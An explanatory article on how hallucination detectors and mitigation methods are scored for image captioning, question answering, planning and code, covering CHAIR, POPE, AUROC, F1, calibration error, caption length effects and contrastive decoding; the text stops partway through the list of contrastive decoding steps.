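# Metrics for hallucination detection and mitigation in image captioning, question answering, control and code generation

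## What a hallucination score measures

Large language models write text by predicting one token, or word fragment, at a time. Vision-language models do the same with an image as part of their input. Both sometimes produce output that reads well but is wrong, called a hallucination. For example, a caption may mention a dog that is not in the photograph, an answer may describe a court case that never took place, a robot's plan may rely on a shelf that the kitchen does not have, or a program may load a software package that does not exist. *Detectors* flag or score suspect outputs without changing them, while *mitigation methods* change what the model produces so that it hallucinates less.

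Researchers judge methods for detecting and reducing hallucinations by metrics such as the share of captions that name an absent object. Each metric covers only part of what makes an output bad, and a method can improve its score just by changing how long the answers are, how often the model answers "yes" or declines to answer, or how often a robot asks a person for help.

A hallucination score can improve while captions leave out more of what is in the picture. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, described 500 photographs in detail with and without CEI. CEI is a mitigation method from the same research group that adds contextual information to one of the model's layers while it writes. It reduced the share of captions that named at least one object not in the picture by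 a third, from 46.6% to 31.0%. The share of named objects that were wrong also fell, from 14.8% to 9.5%, so CEI did more than shorten the captions. But the captions did become shorter, averaging 75 tokens instead of 88, and they named 68.6% of the objects present instead of 79.6%. That is a loss of about one in seven of the real objects named without CEI, which the headline score does not measure.

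On a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, the same method improved the score without clearly improving the captions. The share of captions with a wrong object fell from 33.0% to 30.6%, but the share of named objects that were wrong rose from 9.1% to 9.8%. Coverage of the real objects hardly changed.

### Four characteristics of an output

To say what such a score leaves out, one needs a definition of hallucination that covers plans and programs as well as captions. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, a survey in the journal ACM Computing Surveys, offer one. Most earlier definitions assume a question with a known answer or an image to check against, and a robot choosing its next movement often has neither. Their definition counts an output as a hallucination if it conflicts with constraints, departs from the behaviour that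 people want in actual use, or has nothing to do with the task, even though it may look acceptable in form. It rests on four characteristics:

- **Compliance:** the output meets the hard constraints, those that nobody may ignore.
- **Desirability:** the output tries to meet soft constraints, which a cost or reward function measures.
- **Relevance** ("relevancy" in the survey): the content stays within a defined set of topics.
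- **Plausibility:** the form of the output resembles that of normal outputs in the same domain, according to some function that scores the resemblance.

A hallucination falls short on at least one of compliance, desirability and relevance. A more plausible hallucination is worse, because a user is more likely to trust it.

An image caption from the survey shows that text can fail on one characteristic while meeting others. A vision-language model described a photograph of food on a table, named a drink that was not there, and added that the table showed off the food in an appetizing manner. Both additions sound like part of an ordinary caption. The drink breaks the constraint that every object in the caption must appear in the image. The remark about the food breaks no such constraint, but it is a failure of relevance because it embellishes the description with something that nobody can check.

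The survey describes a question-answering test in which a model must explain the differences between "Platypus LLM" and "Wolf LLM". Platypus is a real family of language models, but the testers invented Wolf. A model that compares the two stays on topic, and its tone may be informative, but it fails on compliance because half of its claims match no fact in any database.

For vehicle control, the survey describes a hypothetical car whose model plots a route to a gas station against the direction of traffic. The route is relevant because it leads to a gas station, and it may also score well on desirability if the soft constraint is to keep the trip short. But it breaks a hard constraint, and efficiency does not make up for that.

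The survey specifies the four characteristics for question answering, captioning, planning and control, but not for code generation. Its examples of hallucination do include faulty code, though, and the definition fits them too. It reports work on robot programs by Hu and colleagues, whose model sometimes wrote code that told the robot to pick up an object while it was already holding something, or to ask for help when no one was near. Either program can run without a syntax error, but the first violates a constraint, and the second, though it violates no constraint, is undesirable because it wastes time and nobody wants it.

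Other surveys define hallucination more narrowly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a response a hallucination when the probability that it agrees with the input or with external knowledge falls below a chosen threshold. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as text that is fluent but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. A plan whose only fault is slowness is not a hallucination under these definitions, but it can be under the wider one.

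Under the wide definition, the developer chooses the constraints and preferences, so two teams can report different hallucination rates for the same outputs and both be right. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) argues instead that researchers should pick out specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination and build detectors for those. The two positions are close in practice, because Chakraborty and colleagues also tell engineers to begin with a list of concrete failures for their own setting, which they can draw from the hard constraints, the preferences of the people affected and trials of the model on varied inputs. The engineers then sort the failures by characteristic and choose a metric for each. Readers need to see the list of failures to interpret a hallucination rate.

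### Which metric goes with which characteristic

Chakraborty and colleagues also sorted the metrics they found in the literature by setting and characteristic. The table shows three of those settings, with the longest entries cut.

| Setting | Compliance | Desirability | Relevance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Accuracy, contradictions, concept probabilities, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore, FActScore and six others | Calibration error, succinctness, over-conservativeness, number of clarifying questions, prudence, preservation, a toxicity classifier | Perplexity, cross-encoder | ROUGE, semantic preciseness |
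| Image captioning | CHAIR, POPE, scoring by a vision-language model, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and three others | CIDEr human alignment, detailedness | CHAIR, POPE | Perplexity, ROUGE, SPICE |
| Planning | Feasibility, action probabilities, plan or action accuracy, action variance, contradictions | Success rate, clarification rate, number of attempts, calibration error, coverage, plan length, unsafe action rate and six others | Action probabilities | Non-compliance rate, preciseness |

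BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE compare the wording of an output with that of a reference text, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. FActScore checks the separate claims in a long answer against a knowledge source. CHAIR counts the objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image, and POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains.

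One metric can serve several characteristics. CHAIR and POPE appear under both compliance and relevance, because an invented object violates the constraint that captions name only what is there and is also a detail that nobody can confirm. But CHAIR counts only objects, so it would miss the sentence about the appetizing table, which is exactly the kind of irrelevant detail the definition describes. Perplexity is listed under relevance for question answering and plausibility for captioning, and coverage under compliance for question answering and desirability for planning. The survey sorts metrics by how particular papers used them, which does not establish that a metric is a good measure of the characteristic. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the survey lists the rate of unsafe actions under desirability, but many engineers would treat avoiding them as a hard constraint.

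A caption that leaves out a real object, as in the opening example, complies with every constraint on truth but is less detailed. This loss belongs in the desirability column, so a researcher who reports only compliance will miss it. For captioning, that column has only two entries, one of which is "detailedness", while the compliance column has nine.

The original table also has a row for image generation, but none for code generation or control. It covers code indirectly, through a note that classifies pass@1 (the share of programming problems a model solves in a single attempt) as a form of accuracy, and through RoboEval, a benchmark for robot programs listed among the planning benchmarks. Alansari and Luqman likewise found that benchmarks for hallucination in code and dialogue were still scarce.

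### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers need a set of outputs, each labeled "hallucinated" or "sound" by a person, a rule or another model. Most detectors give every output a score, and the detector's user sets the threshold above which an output is flagged. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) follows the usual convention of treating hallucinated outputs as the positive class, so a true positive is a hallucination that the detector flags and a false positive is a sound output that it flags.

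Several metrics follow from counting the four possible outcomes. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a comparison of six detection methods, gives the standard formulas for most of them:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations: true positives divided by all flags.
- **Recall**, or the true-positive rate, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of sound outputs that the detector flags.
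- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). It is low if either of them is low.

All four depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated output higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

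AUROC does not reflect the base rate of hallucinations, which affects a detector's precision and F1. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs are hallucinations, a base rate of 5%. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 45 of the hallucinations and 95 of the 950 sound outputs. Its precision is 0.32, or about two false alarms for every real hallucination it flags, and its F1 is 0.47. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were hallucinations, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 50 sound outputs, and both precision and F1 would rise to 0.90.

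AUROC is the same in both cases because recall is calculated only from the hallucinated outputs and the false-positive rate only from the sound ones, so the proportion of hallucinated outputs doesn't affect it. This is an advantage when comparing detectors across datasets, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to deploy one. To reach 90% precision at the 5% base rate with the same recall, the detector could raise only five false alarms among the 950 sound outputs, a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%.

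The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the base rate. It summarises precision over all levels of recall, and a detector that scores at random gets an area about equal to the base rate, which is 0.05 in the first version of the example and 0.5 in the second. An area of 0.4 is therefore well above chance in the first version but below it in the second. Accuracy is of little use when hallucinations are rare. In the first version, the detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while one that never flags anything classifies 950 correctly.

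Base rates differ even more between real test sets than they do in the example. Cherif had four small language models answer 50 questions in each of three domains. In the science domain, where the questions were chosen because people often get them wrong, 93% of the answers were hallucinations. In the commonsense domain only 5 of 200 were, a 37-fold difference. A detector that flags every answer has a precision equal to the base rate, so it would reach 93% precision and an F1 of 0.96 on the science questions, but 2.5% precision and an F1 of 0.05 on the commonsense questions. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the base rate is reported with it.

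AUROC also has problems at such extremes. It was undefined in 18 of Cherif's 72 combinations of method, model and domain, because all the answers were of one class. Which method came first also depended on how the results were combined. When all 600 answers were pooled, self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in its own claims, scored 0.688, against 0.638 for self-consistency, which checks whether repeated answers agree. When Cherif averaged over the combinations, self-consistency came first, with 0.686 against 0.627. Much of its lead came from the commonsense domain, where an AUROC of 0.932 is based on those five hallucinations.

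Three of the six methods also gave somewhat higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. Cherif reversed these methods' scores before reporting the results, and disclosed doing so. Someone who deploys such a detector would need labelled data from the same model to know whether a high score indicates a wrong answer or a correct one.

Calibration error depends on the values of the scores, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. If a detector assigns a 70% probability of hallucination to a group of outputs, about 70% of them should be hallucinations. To compute the expected calibration error, Cherif sorts the outputs into ten bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A detector can have a low calibration error without being useful. In the example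 with 50 hallucinations among 1,000 outputs, a detector that assigns 5% to every output has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives hallucinations the same score as every other output.

None of these numbers measures how well the detector will work on other data. A detector that relies on patterns specific to one dataset can have a high AUROC on that dataset and a low one on others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors* recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with naive classifiers that use only simple features of the training set.

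### Scoring a mitigation method

When two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 answers with the same labels, any difference in their scores comes from the detectors. A mitigation method replaces the answers, so someone has to label the new ones, which may differ from the old ones in length, detail and tone as well as in truth. The denominator of the score can also change. If a caption names ten objects and two are invented, 20% of the named objects are hallucinated. A method that cuts the caption down to five real objects lowers the rate to zero but also removes three correct objects.

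A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a second measure, of what the new outputs lost. For captions, Fazli and colleagues pair the hallucination rate with object recall, the share of the real objects that the caption names. They tested six mitigation methods on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT, object recall tended to fall along with the share of captions that had a wrong object. The correlation was 0.73, though it was calculated from only seven points, the six methods and the unmodified model. One method, CAAC, lowered the share of captions with a wrong object from 33.0% to 30.0% without changing recall.

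They also tested whether the methods preserved other abilities, using MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that should be unanswerable without the image. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. On questions about fine visual detail, only 2 of 18 combinations of method and model gained more than a percentage point. Each category has just 250 questions, so a percentage point is two or three answers, and many of the small changes could be noise. The models are also fairly old and small, with about seven billion parameters. Still, the results show that a lower hallucination rate on captions is not evidence of better vision in general.

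A mitigation method can change how often a model answers "yes", as well as the length of its output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCOR* that, on yes-or-no questions about objects, a method called SID reached 84.70% accuracy and another, AvisC, 84.49%, against 83.12% for the unmodified model. But SID made the model answer "yes" more often, which increased both correct and false "yes" answers. AvisC reduced the false ones, so it is the better method for a user who worries about invented objects, despite its lower accuracy.

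Refusals raise the same difficulty. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing the safety of language models, counts "I don't know" as a safe response in its hallucination tests. This raises the scores of models that often decline to answer, but a separate test penalises needless refusals, so the approach works if readers look at both results.

A method can also worsen a kind of hallucination it doesn't target. *PRISM* (2026) compared common mitigation strategies across several kinds of hallucination and found that training on reasoning tends to reduce reasoning failures but may make a model worse at retrieving knowledge or following instructions. Training a model to follow instructions had roughly the reverse effect. A score averaged over all kinds of hallucination would hide both effects.

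*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) recommends datasets that pair each wrong output with a corrected version, so that researchers can see whether a model repaired the error. These pairs are more useful when the task is to revise a given text than when a method produces a wholly new answer, for which no one has prepared a correction.

### Metrics that are themselves models

Many of the metrics in the table rely on a neural network, including BERTScore and any score from an AI judge (a language model that labels or grades another model's output). In an appendix to their survey, Chakraborty and colleagues warn that such networks offer few statistical guarantees and can report a hallucination where there is none, "effectively hallucinating themselves". Classifiers trained on data unlike the output of the model under test are especially prone to this. Larger judges cover a broader range of data, but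 the survey advises against relying on them too heavily as well. It recommends using detectors that also report a calibrated confidence, and measuring their precision, recall and false-positive rate before deployment.

The survey contains evidence for the warning. Ramakrishna and colleagues wrote questions that have no valid answer and found that automatic metrics agreed poorly with human labels of the responses. Uluoglakci and Temizel, who devised the question about Wolf LLM, found that the measured rate of invalid answers depended on which model judged them. Alansari and Luqman add that attractive formatting and the order of two candidates can sway AI judges. Even so, AI judges are often the best automatic option. Their survey also cites a study in which evaluation by models like GPT-4 agreed with human judgement better than the other automatic metrics did.

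A judge's errors can badly distort the evaluation of mitigation methods. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are hallucinations, and that a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. The reported hallucination rate will be 9.25%. If a mitigation method halves the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only to 7.1%, which understates the improvement. Suppose another method removes no hallucinations but makes the answers shorter and plainer, so that the judge wrongly flags only 2% of the sound ones. The reported rate then falls to 6.4%, lower than for the method that halved the hallucinations.

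## Image captions: counting objects that are not there

The standard hallucination metric for image captions needs no AI judge, because it compares a caption's words with labels that people have already attached to the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced it as CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. They used photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories, such as "dog" and "dining table", and also wrote several captions for each photograph. Scoring a caption takes four steps:

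1. The scorer splits the caption into words and makes each word singular.
2. It uses a list of synonyms to map the words to the 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person". Words that are not on the list drop out. Two-word names need special care, because a "hot dog" must not count as a dog.
3. It builds the set of objects in the image by combining the annotators' outlines with the objects named in the human captions.
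4. It counts every object that the caption names but this set lacks as hallucinated.

The third step needs both sources. The only tables annotators outlined were dining tables, but caption writers also call a coffee table a "table". Caption writers leave out many objects that the outlines include. With either source alone, Rohrbach and colleagues got hallucination rates that were too high.

CHAIR consists of two rates:

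- **Per-object rate** (CHAIRi) = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- **Per-caption rate** (CHAIRs) = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The "s" stands for "sentence", because captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long. The names are easy to confuse, and *OPERA* (2023), a paper on a mitigation method, swaps the two formulas.

### What similarity metrics miss

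Before CHAIR, researchers mostly scored captions by their similarity to human-written ones. CIDEr compares short sequences of words, giving more weight to distinctive sequences. SPICE converts each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, then compares the graphs. Both penalise wrong words, but a caption with enough correct words can still score well.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that training a model to maximise CIDEr often made it hallucinate more. For a captioning model called TopDown, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the per-caption hallucination rate from 8.4% to 13.6%. Another model learned to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, and its hallucination rate fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. For one photograph of a woman on the phone, a caption that described her as sitting on a nonexistent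 bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while one that left out the bench scored 0.54.

CHAIR complemented these metrics. When crowd workers rated captions of 500 images, their ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with CIDEr alone and 0.32 with CIDEr combined with CHAIR.

Newer metrics also use the image. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, to measure how closely a caption matches an image. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) tested many metrics on FOIL, which pairs each original caption with a copy containing one wrong word. SPICE scored the original higher in 75.5% of cases, CIDEr in 85.7% and CLIPScore in 87.2%. RefFLEUR, which has a vision-language model grade the caption, did best at 97.3%. But this test is fairly easy, because the metric only has to rank two short, nearly identical captions. CLIPScore gives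 one number for the whole caption, so it cannot identify the wrong word.

CIDEr is nearly useless for long captions. When Sarto and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 for brief descriptions, its captions averaged 14.5 words and scored 69.6. With a more open prompt, they averaged 49.5 words and scored 0.3, although their CLIPScore rose slightly. A high CIDEr score is also partly a sign that a model has learned the dataset's style, since human captions scored 87.6 against other people's captions of the same images, far below the 146.0 of BLIP-2, a model trained on MSCOCO captions.

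### Why shorter captions score better

Suppose an image contains 12 objects from CHAIR's list, and a caption names 10 objects, two of which are not in the image. The per-object rate is 2/10, or 20%. The caption names eight of the real objects, so recall is 8/12, or 67%. Now suppose the caption's last sentence names three of the 10 objects, including both absent ones. Deleting that sentence leaves seven objects, all real. The per-object rate falls to zero and the caption no longer counts as hallucinated, although the model is no better at recognising objects. Recall falls only to 7/12, or 58%.

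Real captions often follow this pattern, because objects named late are more likely to be wrong. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses only an object's position in the caption. On captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B, its AUROC was 0.832, or 0.846 when they divided the position by the caption's length. The best of seven detectors that use the model's internal signals or output probabilities reached 0.834. Position was less predictive on some newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, it scored 0.742 after the same adjustment, while the best detector scored 0.793. Still, cutting off the end of a caption is an easy way to remove false objects. *Less is More* (2024) included truncation among its comparison methods, and other mitigation papers would be easier to judge if they did the same.

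The per-caption rate also rises with the number of objects a caption mentions, even if the error rate per object stays the same. If each object has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that a caption contains at least one false object is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% with five objects, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) measured how caption length affects hallucination in the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. The per-caption rate was 28.0% with a limit of 64 tokens, 36.5% with 80 and 51.3% with 128. The per-object rate also rose, from 10.7% to 17.9%, so the greater number of objects in longer captions does not fully explain the increase. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged only about nine words.

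At the other extreme, a model that wrote "This is a photograph" for every image would have a per-caption rate of zero. Its per-object rate would be 0/0, which many scorers would presumably also record as zero. Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVFact* that a model can improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects, or only objects that are not on the list.

Shortening captions does not always reduce hallucination, though. *BTS* (2026) tested methods that compare the model's predictions with and without the image. One version cut captions from 83.6 to 69.8 words but raised the per-object hallucination rate.

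The prompt and the length limit therefore have a large effect on CHAIR, and both vary between papers. *Poison as Cure* (2025) asked for short captions and limited responses to 30 characters, to test only the most prominent objects. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asked for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) used the same limit and described it as a control on caption length. But captions usually end after about 100 tokens, so a 512-token limit does little to equalise their lengths.

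### Objects, attributes and relations outside the count

CHAIR misses most of what a detailed caption describes. Wysoczańska and colleagues marked the objects in 100 human-written captions from each of two datasets and checked how many CHAIR's word list matched. It matched 28% in Localized Narratives and only 2% in DOCCI, which has longer and more detailed captions. A language model instructed to list the objects found 97% in both datasets.

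The synonym list is also coarse. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that describes a child playing the drums as a man playing the guitar. CHAIR finds no error, because guitars are not on the list and "man" and "child" belong to the same category. It also misses the error when a model calls a goose a duck, since both are birds.

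Other faults raise the score unfairly. If a real object is missing from both the outlines and the human captions, CHAIR counts it as hallucinated. Chen, Yang and colleagues had to remove "orange" from their tests because the scorer kept counting the colour as the fruit.

Even with a perfect list of objects, CHAIR would miss many errors. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors about objects, including their number and location, from errors about attributes such as colour and errors about the scene, such as how objects relate to each other. If a photograph shows one blue cup to the right of a laptop, a caption that describes three red cups to the laptop's left still gets a CHAIR score of zero, the best possible.

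### Reporting recall as well

The simplest remedy for the length problem is to report object recall, as Fazli and colleagues did. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports the two CHAIR rates along with recall, caption length, precision (one minus the per-object rate) and F1.

F1 on its own can still favour truncation. In the example with 12 objects, it rises from 0.73 to 0.74 when the last sentence goes, because the gain in precision slightly outweighs the loss of recall. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) uses a version that gives precision far more weight, on the grounds that a faithful caption need not mention everything:

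F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β = 0.2

By this formula, the original caption in the example scores 0.79 and the truncated one 0.97. A caption that named two of the 12 objects, with no errors, would score 0.84, more than the original, which named eight. The weighting suits a user who cares almost only about false objects, but it hides most of the loss of detail, though the paper reports caption length separately.

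Mitigation papers from 2026 vary widely in what they report. Sandhu and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts. They linked 32 of LLaVA's 1,024 attention heads (components that control which parts of the input the model draws on) to hallucination, then changed how those heads behave. *Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) and *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) report F1 alongside CHAIR. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) instead reports BLEU, the wording-overlap score.

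| Work | Model | Captions with a false object | Measure of what the caption keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 37.0% → 23.0% | Recall 78% → 70%; length 61.1 → 29.6 words |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% → 30.8% | F1 74.2 → 74.1 |
| Jo and colleagues, 128 tokens | LLaVA-1.5 | 56.2% → 21.0% | F1 70.6 → 74.4 |
| Jo and colleagues, 128 tokens | MiniGPT-4 | 35.0% → 10.8% | F1 69.8 → 68.0 |
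| *Beyond Global Editing* | LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% → 14.6% | BLEU 15.7 → 15.6 |

The unmodified LLaVA-1.5's rate ranges from 20.4% to 56.2% across these papers, so results from different papers are not directly comparable.

F1 can stay stable while recall falls. If precision is one minus the per-object rate, the F1 scores that Kim and colleagues report imply that recall fell from about 65% to 63%. For Jo and colleagues, the same calculation gives a fall from about 62% to 61% on LLaVA-1.5, which is small given the large reduction in false objects, and from about 57% to 52% on MiniGPT-4.

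Sandhu and colleagues' captions became less than half as long, partly because they trained the model to prefer human MSCOCO captions, which are short. To test whether their choice of heads mattered, they repeated the training on randomly chosen heads. On 200 images, training the random heads left the per-caption hallucination rate at 40.0%, while training the selected heads lowered it to 10.0%. This control shows that the selected heads influence the rate, but not whether the rate fell because the model recognizes objects more accurately or only because its captions are shorter.

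Their tests at different token limits help separate the two. With a limit of 128 tokens, the full method reduced the per-caption rate by 58%, from 51.3% to 21.5%, but its captions averaged 43.7 words against 84.2 for the unmodified model. The unmodified model at 64 tokens is a fairer comparison, because its captions averaged 49.5 words. Its rate was 28.0%, which makes the reduction 23%. The method probably prevents some false objects, but much of the 58% reduction comes from shorter captions.

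Some papers omit the numbers needed for such a check. The main CHAIR table in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the per-caption rate falling from 51.0% to 30.8% but includes neither recall nor caption length. Another benchmark, AMBER, has a coverage score that serves the same purpose as recall. *VIGOR* (2026) reports this score, but the AMBER table in *SAKED* (2026) gives the hallucination scores without it.

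### Metrics without a fixed word list

Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR, which covers about 2,400 types of object instead of CHAIR's 80. A language model wrote varied captions, an image generator turned them into about 5,000 pictures, and the original captions served as the reference. To score a new caption, a language model checks whether each object the caption names would be in a picture that fits the reference. In a manual evaluation on four captioning models, OpenCHAIR had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on real and on hallucinated objects) of 93% to 95%, against 77% to 90% for CHAIR.

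The metric's weakness is that it penalizes a model for correctly describing objects that appear in the generated pictures but not in the reference captions. A longer caption is likely to mention more of these objects.

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract objects from the caption and from human references, and adds objects found by an automatic detector to the reference objects. It then matches each object in the caption with a different reference object, choosing the pairs that are most similar in meaning overall. The lowest similarity becomes the caption's score, so one invented object is enough to give the caption a low score. Because similarity is a matter of degree, calling a dog a wolf is penalized less than calling it a potato.

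In expert-labelled captions that had an error, ALOHa identified a hallucinated object 20.3% of the time and CHAIR 6.7%. Both figures are low, partly because some of the errors concerned actions or relations. CHAIR outperformed ALOHa on FOIL, where the false words come from CHAIR's own object list, with an average precision of 92.5% against 61.4%. When Petryk and colleagues built a similar test with objects beyond that list, ALOHa scored 69.5% and CHAIR 58.3%.

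ALOHa still depends on good references, and its results can change when the company behind its language model updates that model. Wysoczańska and colleagues add that ALOHa favours short captions, because each object must be matched to a separate reference.

Their alternative, OVFact, needs no human references. A language model lists the objects in a caption, and image-recognition tools search the picture for each one. Precision is the share they find. For recall, the tools search for 2,792 kinds of object, and the metric estimates how well the caption covers the ones they find. OVFact's precision agreed with human judgements on detailed captions 72.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for ALOHa, and its recall agreed 80.7% of the time. But the tools confirmed only 72% of the objects that people had marked in DOCCI captions, so OVFact would count many correct details, especially small or partly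 hidden objects, as hallucinations.

### Omissions, preferences and embellishments

Recall counts every omitted object as an error, even though a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. How much an omission matters depends on the object and the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that cover more and others preferred captions with fewer mistakes, so no single weighting of precision and recall can suit both groups.

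The two errors can also have different causes. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) call them omission and fabrication. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether particular objects were present in images. In one case the model answered that there was no spoon, although its attention was on the spoon. In another it reported a nonexistent sink next to a toilet, presumably because the two often appear together in training images. A common mitigation method reduced omissions but added fabrications, the reverse of what happened with Sandhu and colleagues' captions. In either case, the overall error rate could stay the same.

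When Ben-Kish and colleagues rewarded a model only for not contradicting the reference captions, its captions became less descriptive. When they rewarded only descriptiveness, the reward did nothing to keep the captions accurate. They therefore used a weighted sum of the two rewards.

Some researchers use AI judges to assess detail. *OPERA* had GPT-4 identify hallucinated sentences and words, and also reported the total number of sentences and words per image, treating higher totals as better. This rewards length even when the extra words add nothing. A desirable caption also has varied wording. *AdaIAT* (2026) found that two rival methods reduced hallucinations but made the wording noticeably more repetitive.

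Asking people which caption they prefer covers all of these qualities at once. Wysoczańska and colleagues used OVFact to select the best fifth of a training set. People preferred captions from a model trained on that subset to captions from a model trained on the full set 68.2% of the time. But a preference test does not show why people chose a caption, so it cannot replace a count of false objects.

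Relevance gets the least attention. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that contradict the image from objects that nobody can verify from it. CHAIR counts both as false if they are on its list and ignores both if they are not. The newer metrics tend to leave out doubtful material. ALOHa removes objects that the caption marks as uncertain, such as "possibly a Frisbee". The version of OpenCHAIR in *AdaIAT* excludes objects that the judge labels "uncertain". OVFact's prompt tells the language model to skip abstract things such as "atmosphere". These exclusions avoid unfair penalties, but they also mean that a caption can include any amount of unverifiable description, such as praise for a meal's appetizing presentation, without affecting its score.

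## Images: yes-or-no questions and the test of contrastive decoding

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, wanted a test without CHAIR's sensitivity to prompts and reliance on word-matching rules. LLaVA's per-object CHAIR rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked it for "a brief description" of some images instead of "a short caption". They therefore asked about one object at a time, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Caption length then doesn't affect the score, and a simple program can grade the answers.

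They called the test POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. Its usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs and six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three sets of 3,000 questions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any objects that are not in the image.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this image.
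- **Adversarial:** missing objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image, such as a keyboard when the image shows a computer mouse.

In POPE, a model hallucinates when it answers "yes" to a question about an object that isn't in the image. "Yes" is the positive class, so precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms. The main metric is F1.

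Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" to almost every question. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to all the popular and adversarial questions, which gave it an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 66.7%. This bias toward "yes" also weakens the paper's evidence that POPE is stable. Four wordings of the question gave LLaVA F1 scores between 66.7% and 68.7%, a much narrower spread than CHAIR's. But a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% under any wording, and LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time under the standard wording, so its score could not vary much.

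The answers were also checked against captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. This is only weak evidence that its answers and captions agree, because the captions averaged about eight words and would have left out most objects anyway.

### How contrastive decoding works

Many mitigation papers use POPE to test *contrastive decoding*, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no retraining. It rests on the idea that a model invents objects when it relies on habits of language instead of the image. If a photograph shows a dining table, for example, the model expects chairs. The method tries to isolate these habits and subtract them:

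1. The model reads the image and the question and gives every possible next token a score.
2. It runs again on a degraded input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and SID keeps only the parts of the image to which the model pays least attention.
3. The method combines the two scores for each token: final score = (1 + α) × original score − α × degraded score. A token that the degraded run favours loses ground, and α sets how much.
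4. A *plausibility cut-off* removes every token whose probability in the original run is below a fraction β of the top token's. Without it, the subtraction could promote a nonsensical token.
5. The model picks from what is left. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

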